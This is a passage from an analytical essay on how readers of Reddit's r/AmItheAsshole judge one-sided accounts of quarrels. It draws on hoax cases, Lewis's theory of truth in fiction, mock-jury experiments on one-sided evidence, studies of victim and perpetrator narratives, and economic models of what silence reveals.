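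In most threads, the other side never appears. WHYY reported on Carson, an Australian teenager who got a phone case for Christmas while his sister got a new car. His post drew almost 700 comments within hours, most of them outraged on his behalf. Carson later admitted that he hadn't really thought he was at fault and had wanted reassurance. His parents had earlier agreed to pay half the cost of a used car for him, and they were still somewhat mystified by his reaction after he confronted them. The judges never heard from them, so nobody knows how the parents' reasons would have affected the votes.

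### A second account of a baby swap

Moderators told Gordon that people have recognised themselves in other users' posts, which led to some interesting conversations with the narrators. A second account presented as the other person's could show how much readers had relied on the first, but only if the narrator didn't write both.

*Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?* (Reagle, 2025), a talk on the history of advice writing, uses a series of posts from 2022 as its main example. A user called fullyfaithfulwife described a marital crisis on r/relationships, a neighbouring advice forum. Two weeks later, she wrote on r/legaladvice that a hospital had switched two babies, so the five-year-old she was raising was not biologically hers or her husband's. She was afraid of losing the girl.

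Her husband had also given his side. According to the wife, he recognised his own marriage in a story on Mark Narrations, a YouTube channel that reads out Reddit stories. Many of the comments about him were unkind. He asked to tell his side from her account so that people would "stop trashing him", and she asked readers to be nice.

Readers had judged him before anyone knew about the switch. Reagle describes the saga's moral question as one of infidelity and distrust. If the hospital did switch the babies, the wife could have been faithful and the husband could still have had reason for his doubts. A reader of the first post who assumed one of them must be to blame would have missed this explanation. As with the two missing hours at the dinner, this is a mistake only if the reader was trying to judge the events.

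However, the second account may not have been independent. In 51 days, the family repeated the genetic tests, hired a lawyer and a private investigator, found their biological child, settled with the hospital and began adoption proceedings. One reader compared the story to a television series that rushed everything into its last episode. Moderators removed posts from three forums, and one post carried the tag "Suspected fake". Reagle found no such story on Mark Narrations. He remarks that if the story was a hoax, its author knew which topics and forums to exploit.

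None of this proves that the saga was invented, but it shows why two accounts are not always better evidence than one. If a husband and wife each write about a real quarrel, both texts depend on what happened, so a fact that both admit is probably true. But if one person invents both texts, their agreement shows only that the author was consistent. Forum readers usually can't establish that there are two authors. Separate user accounts don't settle the question, because some hoaxers use them to create several unreliable narrators, as the writer Laura Michet notes in *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit*.

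### Stories with no events behind them

Advice columns have attracted hoaxes for centuries. Reagle's earliest example dates from 1693, when the playwright Elkanah Settle sent a letter under a false name to *The Athenian Mercury*, which printed it with thanks. Settle revealed the trick in a play two months later. In 1978 the columnist Ann Landers fell for a hoax about houseplants, and in 2004 someone sent *Dear Abby* a plot from *The Simpsons*.

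The best-documented hoaxer on Reddit may be the pseudonymous CartoonsHateHer, whose *Troll Handbook* (2020) recounts 77 hoaxes on 16 forums, according to Reagle. The book shows that one person can post many invented stories, but we can't use it to estimate what share of all posts are false, because it leaves out hoaxers who never confess and honest narrators whom readers wrongly accuse.

AI has made it easier to write a plausible post. In a 2025 blog post, *how much of reddit is just ai slop*, Datomancer estimates that 23% of posts on r/AmItheAsshole are "potentially" AI-written. That figure is weak evidence, because methods for detecting AI writing are unreliable. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) cite tests in which detectors did no better than chance, and others in which detectors wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers.

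Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023. r/AmItheAsshole was not the largest forum that any of them moderated, so the findings may not apply exactly to it. Eight worried that AI writing would spread distrust, including through false accusations against honest members. A moderator of r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, objected that nobody can change a poster's view if the view came from ChatGPT. Lloyd and colleagues found that moderators enforced their restrictions on AI writing with slow and inaccurate rules of thumb.

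An AI-written post can still describe real events. Three of the moderators mentioned people who used AI to improve their English. If the narrator of the dinner post had done this, the evening would be real, but the word "humiliated" might have come from the model. In that case, a judge who took it as a sign of self-pity would be judging the narrator on a word the narrator didn't choose.

### Can a vote on a fake story be about events?

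Invented posts seem to offer a simple argument for the face-value reading, because a vote can't accurately judge events that never happened. Michet observes that many fake stories are very popular even while some readers keep pointing out that they are fake. Michet thinks many readers can tell but engage anyway because invented conflicts let them debate more extreme moral questions. If people judge these posts in the usual way while believing them false, perhaps they judge the story as told in every other case too.

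The observation behind this argument is less reliable than it looks. The readers who call a story fake may not be the ones who vote on it, and those who do both may mean their vote conditionally, as in "if this is true, you're the asshole". Michet's account is also informal. It covers several forums and the places where people repost their stories, and it includes no count of votes from people who said they disbelieved a post.

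The conclusion doesn't follow even if the observation is right. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in "Truth in Fiction" (1978), an essay on how claims can be true in a story that never states them. For example, Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. Arthur Conan Doyle didn't need to say so, because he gave Holmes an address in Baker Street and readers can consult a map of London.

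Lewis considers possible worlds in which someone tells the same story as known fact. A claim is true in the fiction if some such world where it holds is more like ours, overall, than any such world where it fails. Baker Street is near Paddington in the worlds most like ours, so that is true in the stories. His second version compares these worlds instead with the world as the author's community generally believed it to be, so a shared mistake about London could help determine what is true in the stories.

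This also applies to a forum post. Suppose a bored student invented the whole birthday dinner. People seldom insult a guest at their own party for no reason, so in the worlds most similar to ours where a narrator gives this account, the sister probably had a reason, even if the student never thought of one. A judge who suspects a provocation and votes YTA can therefore be reconstructing events inside the fiction.

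Lewis's condition that the narrator tells the story "as known fact" has an exception for stories whose teller purports to be doing something else, such as raving. For these, we should imagine worlds in which the telling really is what it purports to be. A post on r/AmItheAsshole purports to be one party's account of a quarrel, so the relevant worlds include some in which the narrator exaggerates and leaves things out. Without this exception, the condition, taken strictly, would make everything in the post true, including the claim that the sister was "completely out of line".

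This reply fits Michet's description of the audience. Michet writes that readers enjoy speculating about what narrators leave unsaid almost as much as they enjoy the story, and that fake posts have the appeal of an unreliable narrator. Readers would have little reason to speculate if they were rating only the text.

Reconstructing a fiction still differs from reconstructing a real evening. Lewis thought it absurd to ask for the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, the policeman in the Holmes stories, because nothing in the stories or their background settles it. The narrator's arrival time at an invented dinner is probably unsettled too. The sister may have had some reason for her remark, but worlds where the narrator arrived late may be no closer to ours than worlds where the narrator forgot to buy a present. At a real dinner, the narrator arrived at a particular time, and a guest could supply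 it.

An experiment could give two groups the same post and tell only one of them that it was invented. The face-value reading predicts that the groups would vote alike, but judges who reconstruct events inside the fiction might do so too. Matching votes would therefore count only against a narrow version of the reconstruction reading, in which judges must believe that the events took place. A more informative experiment would vary the text, for instance by adding or removing the sister's sudden outburst, and test whether readers who know the story is fiction still suspect the narrator of hiding something.

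### When judges see one another's votes

*Scruples* acknowledges that forum judges can read one another's comments before voting, and *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) warns that Reddit's votes depend partly on the order in which things happen. Two judges' verdicts on the same text therefore need not be independent. In the notation used earlier, *P*(*y*₁, *y*₂ | *x*) need not equal *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*).

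*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* tested this with 2,159 people in 2026. The researchers chose 135 posts from the forum and tallied 54,827 verdicts on them. Each participant read two of the posts, judged whether the narrator was at fault and rated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of forum users agreed and disagreed with them, some saw how certain the users on each side were, and some saw both. A control group sorted the post by topic instead. Everyone then judged the narrator and rated their confidence again.

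The researchers called a judgment "weakened" if the participant changed the verdict or kept it with less confidence. This happened to 5.3% of judgments in the control group, 15.9% among people who had seen how divided the forum was, 10.6% among those who saw only how certain each side was, and 12.1% among those who saw both. The information also made some people more confident. Among judgments where confidence could still rise, 8.6% strengthened in the control group and 25.9% among those who had seen the division.

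Participants learned nothing new about the conflict. The forum users whose votes produced the percentages had no special access to the events, although some may have read the narrator's later replies. A participant who moved towards the majority might have suspected they had missed a detail in the post or simply conformed. Either way, the second verdict reflected other people's votes as well as the participant's own reading.

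The experiment doesn't measure how large this effect is on the forum. The researchers deliberately included many divisive posts, and the 15.9% includes people who kept their verdict and only lost confidence. Forum judges also see comments containing arguments, which could persuade them more effectively than percentages. Goglia and colleagues studied 4,695 threads before and after the result appeared. Later judges tended to agree with the majority on whether the verdict should be positive or negative, but to choose a different code, and a smaller share of comments contained a verdict at all. That study wasn't randomised, so the agreement on direction may be partly due to everyone having read the same post.

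Even a weak dependence greatly reduces how much a large tally can tell us. If every pair of votes on a post has the same correlation *ρ*, then *n* votes are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones for estimating how judges in general would vote. With 40 votes and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about eight. With 4,000 votes it is still just under ten, so the size of a popular thread offers little protection.

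Early comments may also affect how later judges read the post. If the first popular comment on the birthday dinner is "NTA, what a horrible thing to say to a guest," later judges may think mainly about the insult. If it is instead "Why would she say that at her own party?", the same judges may look for what the narrator left out.

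## Mock jurors who knew they had heard one side

A comment like "Why would she say that at her own party?" can change a vote only if the voter had not already taken the question into account. Forum judges may fail to allow for the missing side even though they know the narrator is involved in the conflict. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) reports a test of this kind of judgment using mock legal disputes. Students read one side's arguments, with repeated reminders that the other side's were missing, and predicted how people who had read both would vote. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read.

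### The arrest of David Thornton

Brenner and colleagues simplified six real legal cases and split each into a neutral background, the plaintiff's arguments and the defendant's arguments. In the case they print in full, union representative David Thornton is visiting a branch of Thrifty Drug. The manager tells him to stop talking to employees on the shop floor and to see them in a back room during their breaks. The union contract lets the store require this, but the store has never done so before. Thornton would rather be arrested than comply or leave. The police handcuff him for trespassing, but the charges are dropped, and he sues for false arrest.

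Thornton argues that the manager changed a rule that had stood for three years, that the store never meant to prosecute and only wanted to intimidate a union man, and that the arrest was humiliating. The store replies that Article 10 of the contract gave the manager this right, that it had suspended the old practice because the conversations took too long, and that it doesn't matter how recent the change was.

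A participant assigned to Thornton's side read the background and Thornton's arguments, then guessed how many of 20 jurors had ruled for Thornton. The jurors were other students who had read everything and voted without discussion. The participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number.

The researchers made it easy to correct for the missing side. They told participants that the side each of them read had been chosen at random, and they wrote arguments that a reader could largely foresee. For example, the background said that the contract allowed the manager's demand, so a reader could guess that the store would cite the contract.

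### How far one side moved the predictions

In the first experiment, 137 students at San Jose State University read about two civil, two criminal and two child custody cases. In the third, 203 students watched videotapes of actors arguing the two civil cases as lawyers would in closing speeches. The table gives the average number of jurors, out of 20, whom participants expected to favour the plaintiff.

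| What participants had heard or read | Written arguments, six cases | Videotaped arguments, two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's side only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's side only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

Participants' predictions differed by 2.8 votes depending on which side they happened to read, and by 4.9 votes when they watched a video instead. Video may be more persuasive, but the choice of cases also contributed to the larger gap, since the two civil cases used on video had already produced an average gap of 3.6 votes in writing.

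A reader can reasonably move a little after hearing one side, because its arguments may turn out better or worse than expected. But these movements should cancel out over many cases. Let *V* be the number of jurors who vote for the plaintiff, *B* the background and *A* one side's arguments. Someone who allows properly for the missing side predicts E[*V* | *B*, *A*], and the average of this over all the arguments that side might have made is

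E[ E[*V* | *B*, *A*] | *B* ] = E[*V* | *B*]

Hearing from the plaintiff therefore shouldn't generally raise predictions. But in the first experiment, people who heard the plaintiff's side predicted 2.0 more votes than people who had only the background, while those who heard the defendant's side predicted 0.8 fewer. Predictions were higher after the plaintiff's side than after the defendant's in all six cases.

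The errors that Brenner and colleagues report imply that jurors in the first experiment favoured the plaintiff in just under half of their votes. People who had read only the defendant's side therefore estimated that share almost exactly on average, while people who had read both sides overestimated it. Because reading one side did not always reduce accuracy, the evidence of bias is the gap between the estimates of groups that differed only in which side they had read.

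Participants who had read only one side also gave slightly narrower 90% ranges than those who had read both, at 10.4 votes against 11.1, even though missing half the arguments should have made them less sure of their predictions. Practice might explain some of the difference, because participants with partial information always began with two background-only cases and their ranges narrowed as they went on. But the video experiment, which didn't use that order, found the same difference of 0.7 votes. Brenner and colleagues think people feel confident when their information is consistent, as one side's case usually is.

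### Why evenly matched disputes swing furthest

The gap in the first experiment ranged from half a vote in one case to 5.9 votes in another. To find out why, Brenner and colleagues used ratings from a second experiment, in which 54 Stanford students read both sides of every case and scored how persuasive each side was. The gap tended to be larger when the two scores were close (a correlation of −0.75 between the gap and the difference in scores), when both sides were persuasive (0.46), and when the jurors had split evenly (−0.40 with the size of their majority). With only six cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to reach the usual 5% level of significance, and none of these does.

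Still, the pattern makes sense. When both sides have a strong case, the missing arguments are the ones that would have most changed the reader's prediction. Hearing one side also shifts the prediction less when the background already favors one party. Suppose that hearing only the plaintiff doubles the odds a reader gives that each juror will vote for the plaintiff. In an even case, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, and the prediction rises from 10 votes out of 20 to 13.3. If the reader already expects 18 votes for the plaintiff, the odds go from 9:1 to 18:1, which adds less than one vote.

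On the forum, this bias would most affect conflicts in which both people have a good case. These can be hard to spot, because an omission like the two missing hours can turn what would have been a divided vote into a nearly unanimous one. Researchers who look for such conflicts by looking for divided votes could therefore miss the ones in which hearing only one side affected the vote most.

### Knowing about the other side and thinking about it

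The fourth experiment tested a simple remedy on 149 Stanford students. Each read one side of each civil case. Half made their predictions as before, while the other half first rated whether they expected the missing arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Answering that question cut the gap between the two sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

On average, students rated the unseen arguments only slightly weaker than the ones in front of them, at 2.8 on a scale where 3 meant equal. So the students who skipped the question probably didn't have a low opinion of the other side. They seem to have given it little thought when they made their predictions, even though the instructions kept mentioning it. (The question may also have hinted at what the researchers wanted, and some students may have adjusted their answers accordingly.)

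Brenner and colleagues asked the students who had rated the other side whether seeing both sides would make them more confident. Sixty percent said it would, and 25% expected to be less confident. Most people therefore understood the right principle, but the ranges in the other experiments were inconsistent with it.

Other research has also found that people can know their information is unreliable and still not correct for it. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants were influenced by sources marked as 50% reliable, no better than a coin toss. They reported more influence when more of these sources agreed with their choice. The bias didn't significantly reduce their accuracy, so they may have had little reason to resist it. Forum judges have even less reason, because nobody ever tells them what really happened.

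Repetition can be equally hard to correct for. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, participants favoured the arguments they had met most often, sometimes even after being warned about this bias. Comments on a forum post can give the narrator's points the same advantage by quoting and paraphrasing them, while the sister's reasons appear only if someone guesses them.

### From the mock jury to the forum

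Brenner and colleagues intended the arguments to add no facts to the background, so a reader who fully set aside the advocacy would have made the same prediction whichever side they had read. Their experiments are therefore closest to a test of discounting. At least in Thornton's case, however, the arguments did add facts. The three years during which the old rule stood appear only in Thornton's arguments, and the store's reason for suspending the rule appears only in the store's.

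A forum narrator also supplies the background facts. If Thornton had posted about the arrest, the post might have begun "A manager had me handcuffed for doing my job" and never mentioned the contract. In the experiment, every participant knew about the contract, including those who read only Thornton's side. Forum judges may have to correct for missing facts as well as missing arguments, which is harder, and these experiments didn't test how well people do that.

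The participants also had no particular reason to distrust the speaker, because they were randomly assigned a side to hear and the written arguments were third-person summaries. A forum narrator has a personal stake in the verdict, and judges might be more suspicious than the students were or, if the narrator sounds hurt, more sympathetic.

Finally, the students predicted votes instead of casting them. A prediction about how 20 fully informed jurors voted has a correct answer, and finding it requires allowing for the missing side. Forum voters need to do this only under the reconstruction reading, in which they judge the events behind the story. In the second experiment, voting first made no reliable difference to the predictions of people who had read both sides, but Brenner and colleagues never asked people who had read only one side for their own verdict.

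No direct replication of the four experiments seems to have been published, but later studies with other designs fill some of these gaps. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, did ask people to decide for themselves. Their 1,261 participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended either merging it with another school or keeping it separate. A control group read three arguments for each option and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one option.

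In the control group, 55% recommended the merger, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who had read only the arguments against it. People who had read only one side considered themselves as well informed as the control group and were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

Gehlbach and colleagues did not tell anyone that arguments were missing, so their study can't show how much a warning would have helped. Half of the one-sided readers later got the remaining arguments. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds that these groups' final recommendations were indistinguishable from the control group's. This is encouraging for forum threads in which the missing facts come out, provided that judges see them and update their votes.

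### One adviser, or two who disagree

Some studies have asked people questions with known answers, which resembles reconstructing events more than predicting votes does. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), participants answered questions about a story they could see only in small pieces. They heard either a consultant arguing for one answer or two debaters arguing against each other. Human consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, and human debaters 3.5%. Even so, participants' stated confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate. At confidence levels below 90%, they tended to be overconfident after hearing a human consultant.

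*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the same two arrangements and measured people's confidence before and after. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (counted as 0 or 1), so lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while a single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. People who had heard one adviser would have scored better by always answering "50%", which gives a score of 0.25.

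A forum vote does not record this overconfidence. The codes have no option for "probably", so a judge who is 55% sure that the narrator is blameless casts the same NTA vote as one who is 99% sure.

### When the dispute is personal

In *Venting makes people prefer—and preferentially support—us over those we vent about*, Krems, Merrie and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to an everyday quarrel than disputes involving schools and lawsuits. They asked people to imagine a friend complaining about a mutual friend. In most versions, the speaker complained that the absent friend had cancelled dinner at the last minute, leaving the speaker alone in the restaurant.

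In one of the six experiments, two versions of a complaint about the same cancelled dinner differed in little besides tone. In one the speaker sighed and was "frustrated and hurt", and in the other the speaker huffed and was "frustrated and angry". On a scale from −5 to +5, listeners felt warmer towards the hurt speaker (2.82) than towards the absent friend (1.33). When the speaker was angry, the scores were 2.21 for the speaker and 2.01 for the friend, which did not differ significantly. In another experiment, listeners heard either the hurt complaint or one containing an insult, then divided ten raffle tickets between the speaker and the absent friend. The hurt speaker received 6.3 tickets on average and the insulting speaker 5.7.

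These listeners had heard only one side and could easily have assumed that the absent friend had an excuse. But Krems and colleagues measured affection and generosity and never asked who was to blame, so the results may bear more on how people see the narrator than on how they judge conduct. The results do show that the wording of a personal grievance can change listeners' loyalties when the reported facts stay the same, and a narrator who sounds hurt may do better than one who attacks.

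People who tell a slanted story may not correct for the slant either. In *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time*, McGregor and Holmes (1999) had participants write a story about a couple's conflict that played down one partner's responsibility and exaggerated the other's. Although the participants knew they were writing a biased account, they assigned blame in line with it two weeks later. Another of the studies found a similar effect eight weeks after people told stories about conflicts in their own relationships. If forum narrators are similar, asking one for a fairer version a month later may not produce one.

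### When listeners correct too much

Suspicion of a speaker can remove the advantage of telling only one side. In their last experiment, Krems and colleagues added that the absent friend had recently started dating a man the speaker probably had a crush on, and the hurt speaker no longer had a significant advantage over the friend. But a rival's motive for complaining doesn't make a cancelled dinner acceptable, so if listeners dismissed the complaint because of the motive, some may have overcorrected. We can't be sure, because the hint also gave them a separate reason to think less of the speaker.

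A weak argument can backfire. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) give the example of a prosecutor whose only witness offers circumstantial evidence. Hearing that witness may make a juror less likely to think the defendant is guilty. They argue that this should happen only when listeners expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them.

It need not be an overcorrection. Suppose that a prosecutor can find a strong witness in 80% of cases against guilty defendants and 20% of cases against innocent ones, and always calls the strongest available. A juror who began at even odds and sees only a weak witness should lower the probability of guilt to 20%. The inference goes wrong if the prosecutor had a strong witness and simply chose badly. Forum narrators are amateurs, and a clumsy defence of the decision to leave a dinner may come from a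 poor writer with an excellent reason. (Judges can also draw conclusions from facts that a narrator deliberately withholds, but a weak argument can backfire even when nothing is missing.)

The evidence that people correct too little for a missing side is stronger than the evidence that they correct too much. Brenner and colleagues repeatedly found undercorrection among people who knew they had heard only one side, while the possible cases of overcorrection depend on a suspicious motive or a disappointing argument. No comparable experiment has measured forum judges' corrections against a full account of the same conflict.

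### What a partly corrected vote looks like

These results make the discounting and reconstruction readings harder to rule out, and also harder to rely on. Let *t* be the probability that the narrator of the dinner post was at fault if we accept the post as told, and let *r* be the probability after proper allowance for the sister's side. A judge who corrects by a fraction *k* works with

*t* + *k*(*r* − *t*)

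With *k* = 0 the judge takes the post at face value, and with *k* = 1 the judge corrects adequately. Suppose *t* is 10% and *r* is 60%. A judge with *k* = 0.4 arrives at 30% and votes NTA, the same vote as a judge with *k* = 0. The vote changes to YTA only when *k* exceeds 0.8. A thread full of votes for the narrator could therefore come from judges who all tried to work out what happened but corrected too little.

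The same formula covers discounting if *r* is instead the probability that follows from the stated facts without the spin. In both cases, we can infer little about *k* from a judge's assurance that "there are two sides to every story". Brenner and colleagues' participants knew this from their instructions and still leaned towards the side they had read.

Researchers could adapt the fourth experiment to forum posts by having some judges vote as usual and asking others to first rate how strong the other party's account would probably be. If the question made no difference, the judges might already have been considering the other side, or they might have been assessing only the story as told. If it moved votes towards YTA, we'd expect that from judges who cared about the events but had corrected too little for hearing only one side. But the question could also lead judges who normally take stories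 at face value to start reconstructing the events.

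## What narrators leave out, and what readers infer from it

A judge who tries to reconstruct a quarrel has to guess what the narrator left out, and nobody on the forum can check the guess against the full story. Psychologists have avoided this problem by giving people a complete story and seeing what they keep when they retell it. Economists have studied what people conclude when someone doesn't mention a fact they know, though in these studies the fact is usually a number rather than a detail of a quarrel.

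### The same story from two sides

Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, gave participants a story in which a student promises to help a roommate with coursework and then backs out, and the roommate gets a low grade. Some participants identified with the student who broke the promise, others with the roommate, and each then retold the story in their own words. A control group identified with neither.

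Everyone had read the same text, so the researchers could compare each retelling with the original. People in the two roles distorted the story about equally, and significantly more than the control group did. They distorted it mainly by leaving out facts that didn't suit their role.

| Role | Left out or played down | Played up |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | How serious the harm was, and their own responsibility for it | Mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts |
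| Victim | The good things the perpetrator did | Details showing how serious the harm was |

A perpetrator who never mentions the low grade omits a fact, while a victim who spends three sentences on it adds spin, since the grade was already in the story and only the emphasis is new. Embellishment is harder to classify. "I was having a terrible week" spins the broken promise, but "I had two exams that week" invents a fact if the original story had no exams. Under the discounting reading, a judge would ignore the terrible week but accept the exams as fact.

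The narrator of the birthday dinner post is both a victim, having been insulted, and a perpetrator, having arrived two hours late. From the experiment, we would expect the narrator to dwell on the insult and leave out the lateness, as the post does. We would also expect the narrator to omit anything kind the sister did that evening, such as keeping the food warm.

Since victims distorted their accounts as much as perpetrators did, an omission is poor evidence of guilt. A reader who takes omissions as a sign of guilt would blame many of the people who were wronged.

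In one of the three studies, participants told the story again three to five days later. In another, Stillwell and Baumeister told some participants to make their version as accurate as possible. In all three studies, participants in both roles still distorted the story more than the control group did. The forum's request for both sides of the story is similar to the instruction to be accurate, and these results give little reason to expect it to reduce distortion much.

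The participants had nothing at stake, though. A forum narrator may have to answer to an angry family, and so might slant the story more than they did, or less if a relative is likely to find the post.

### Accounts of real anger

In an earlier study of people's own quarrels, *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman, 1990), each participant described one occasion when somebody had made them angry and one when they had made somebody else angry. The same people wrote both kinds of account, so differences between the two can't come from victims and perpetrators being different sorts of people.

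When narrators were the perpetrators, they generally described their actions as meaningful and understandable. They treated the incident as closed, with no lasting consequences. When they were the victims, they tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible, and as part of a long history of continuing harm and grievance.

No one knows what happened in these quarrels, so some of the difference may be real. People asked to describe a time they angered someone may choose a minor incident, which probably does have fewer consequences. The 1997 experiment ruled out that explanation by giving participants a story instead of letting them choose their own.

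The Prindle Institute's columnist watches for a "sudden turn", or unexplained outburst, but victims' accounts like these make it a less reliable clue. The other person's perspective is usually missing, but the narrator may not be hiding it, because an insult may really have seemed to come from nowhere to the person insulted.

A long, detailed post can be just as one-sided as a short one, at least if adults resemble the children in one study. For *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) collected two stories from each of 112 children and teenagers, one about a time when another child hurt them and one about a time when they hurt another child. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed, although the children interpreted the conflicts differently in each.

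Role also changes how people see an act even when they cannot leave anything out. In *I and My Friends are Good People*, participants read a short description of a rude act and imagined having either done it or suffered it. Those who imagined doing it rated the act more favourably than those who imagined suffering it (4.52 against 3.74) and were more inclined to attribute it to a temporary cause (8.71 against 7.03 on the scale for that question). They were also more inclined to blame the situation, but that difference was not statistically significant.

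The gap in the favourability ratings is 0.39 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen perpetrator would rate the act more kindly than a randomly chosen victim about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is modest, but it comes from perspective alone. A narrator who sees the act this way will choose milder words for it without meaning to mislead.

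*Is the victim-perpetrator asymmetry stronger in situations where blame is being assigned?* (McCarthy, Rivers and colleagues, 2022) tested whether asking who is to blame, much as the forum does, widens the gap between victims' and perpetrators' ratings of harm, and found that the gap did not change in either of two studies. Participants in one study read about an aggressive act from the victim's or the perpetrator's side, and those in the other recalled a real incident. The researchers told half of each group that they wanted to determine who was more to blame. Everyone then rated how harmful the act was.

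That counts against the idea that the forum's question itself produces slanted accounts. But the participants rated harm on a scale and didn't have to tell anyone a story, so we can't tell from the study whether talk of blame makes people leave more out.

A narrator's slant can also favour the other person. McGregor and Holmes mention a 1993 experiment by Murray and Holmes in which researchers planted a doubt about people's romantic partners, and the participants told stories that made the doubt less threatening. A narrator who opens with "my boyfriend is wonderful, but" may be leaving out facts that would help their own case. If so, a judge who always corrects against the narrator would move further from the truth.

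### When the narrator no longer remembers

Few people post about a family quarrel before complaining to somebody about it, and complaining can change what they remember.

Tversky and Marsh (2000), in *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*, had participants read a story, write a slanted letter about one of its characters, and later recall the original. The letters contained more of the details that supported their slant. The slant then affected how much participants recalled, and their mistakes tended to fit it.

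Rehearsal is part of the explanation, since people practise the details they retell and neglect the others. But it can't be all of it, because memory shifted even in an experiment where the slanted letters contained the same amount and kinds of information as neutral ones, and in another where they contained little or no specific information. Tversky and Marsh conclude that taking a perspective reorganises the memory.

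The purpose of a retelling also affects what narrators leave out. In *Telling a Story or Telling It Straight* (2004), Dudukovic, Marsh and Tversky asked people to retell a story three times, some accurately and others entertainingly. The entertaining versions contained more emotion and fewer references to what the characters saw and heard. On a later test, the people who had aimed for accuracy recalled the most events and exaggerated least. The groups did equally well at recognising material from the story, so the entertainers may have remembered more than they recalled unprompted.

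A forum narrator who wants to be read has reason to entertain. After telling the dinner story to three friends, the narrator might write the post without thinking about having arrived two hours late. A judge trying to reconstruct events lacks that fact whether the narrator forgot it or hid it, but the difference matters a great deal to a judge of character. The recognition result also suggests that a specific question ("What time did you get there?") may recover a fact that a general request for both sides does not.

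### Why silence should give the narrator away

If readers know that tellers leave out bad news, they can treat silence as bad news. Two 1981 papers by economists, Sanford Grossman's "The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality" and Paul Milgrom's "Good News and Bad News", show that under the right conditions this reasoning leaves almost nobody able to gain by keeping quiet. This is known as the unravelling argument.

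Suppose a fact about the narrator has a quality from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. For the birthday dinner, 5 could mean arriving early to help in the kitchen and 1 could mean arriving two hours late with no excuse. The narrator can reveal the true number or say nothing, but cannot lie. The narrator wants the reader to estimate as high a number as possible.

1. A naive reader treats silence as uninformative and assumes the average, 3. Narrators with a 4 or 5 then speak up because silence would make them look worse than they are. A narrator with a 3 has nothing to gain either way.
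2. A reader who sees this realises that the silent narrators have a 1, 2 or 3, and assumes 2 on average. Now narrators with a 3 speak up as well.
3. Only the 1s and 2s are left, so the reader assumes 1.5, and narrators with a 2 do better by admitting it.
4. Silence now means 1.

A fully sceptical reader therefore assumes the worst about anything a narrator leaves out, and is right to do so. A narrator who was two hours late gains nothing by omitting that fact.

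The argument needs readers who reason this way, and it can fail even if many do. Imagine that 60% of readers always assume 3 and the other 40% correctly work out which narrators are silent. If the 1s and 2s keep quiet, the careful readers assume 1.5, and the average estimate is

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4

This is more than 2 but less than 3, so narrators with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, while those with a 3 do better by speaking. Silence helps the first group because some readers are naive, and the other readers can't prevent this by being careful. On a forum that publishes one overall verdict, a narrator may not need to fool the careful readers.

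### Why innocent narrators are silent too

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that the reader knows the teller has the information. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in "Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information" (1985). In his model, investors can't tell whether a company's managers have received a piece of news. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for managers who have received no news.

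The same five numbers show how much protection this gives. Suppose a teller who doesn't know the number has to stay silent, while one who knows it can choose whether to reveal it. Suppose also that readers are fully rational and know what share of tellers are informed.

| Share of tellers who know the number | Who chooses silence | What a rational reader assumes from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only the 1s | 1.0 |
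| 90% | Only the 1s | 1.7 |
| 50% | The 1s and 2s | 2.6 |
| 10% | The 1s and 2s | 2.9 |

In the last row, the perfectly rational reader behaves almost exactly like the naive one, who assumes 3.

A forum narrator always knows when they arrived at dinner, so the counterpart to Dye's uninformed manager is a narrator who never thought arrival times had anything to do with the quarrel. Most omissions in a post are of this kind. The dinner post also doesn't mention a present, the weather, last Christmas or whether the narrator was drunk. A judge who assumed the worst about each omission would conclude that the narrator arrived two hours late, drunk and without a present, after ruining last Christmas, and could reach a similarly harsh verdict on any post on the site.

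What a silence reveals depends on what an innocent person would have said. Let *h* be the probability, before reading, that the narrator has a particular damaging fact to hide. Let *w* be the probability that a narrator with such a fact leaves it out, and *s* the probability that a narrator without one says nothing on the subject. After a silence, the probability that the damaging fact exists is

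*hw* / (*hw* + (1 − *h*)*s*)

The first example is lateness. Suppose 20% of narrators were late (*h*) and 80% of late narrators leave it out (*w*). Punctual guests hardly ever mention that they were punctual, so suppose 95% of them say nothing about it (*s*). If a narrator doesn't say when they arrived, the chance that they were late is about 17%. This is slightly below the original 20% because some late narrators would have admitted it.

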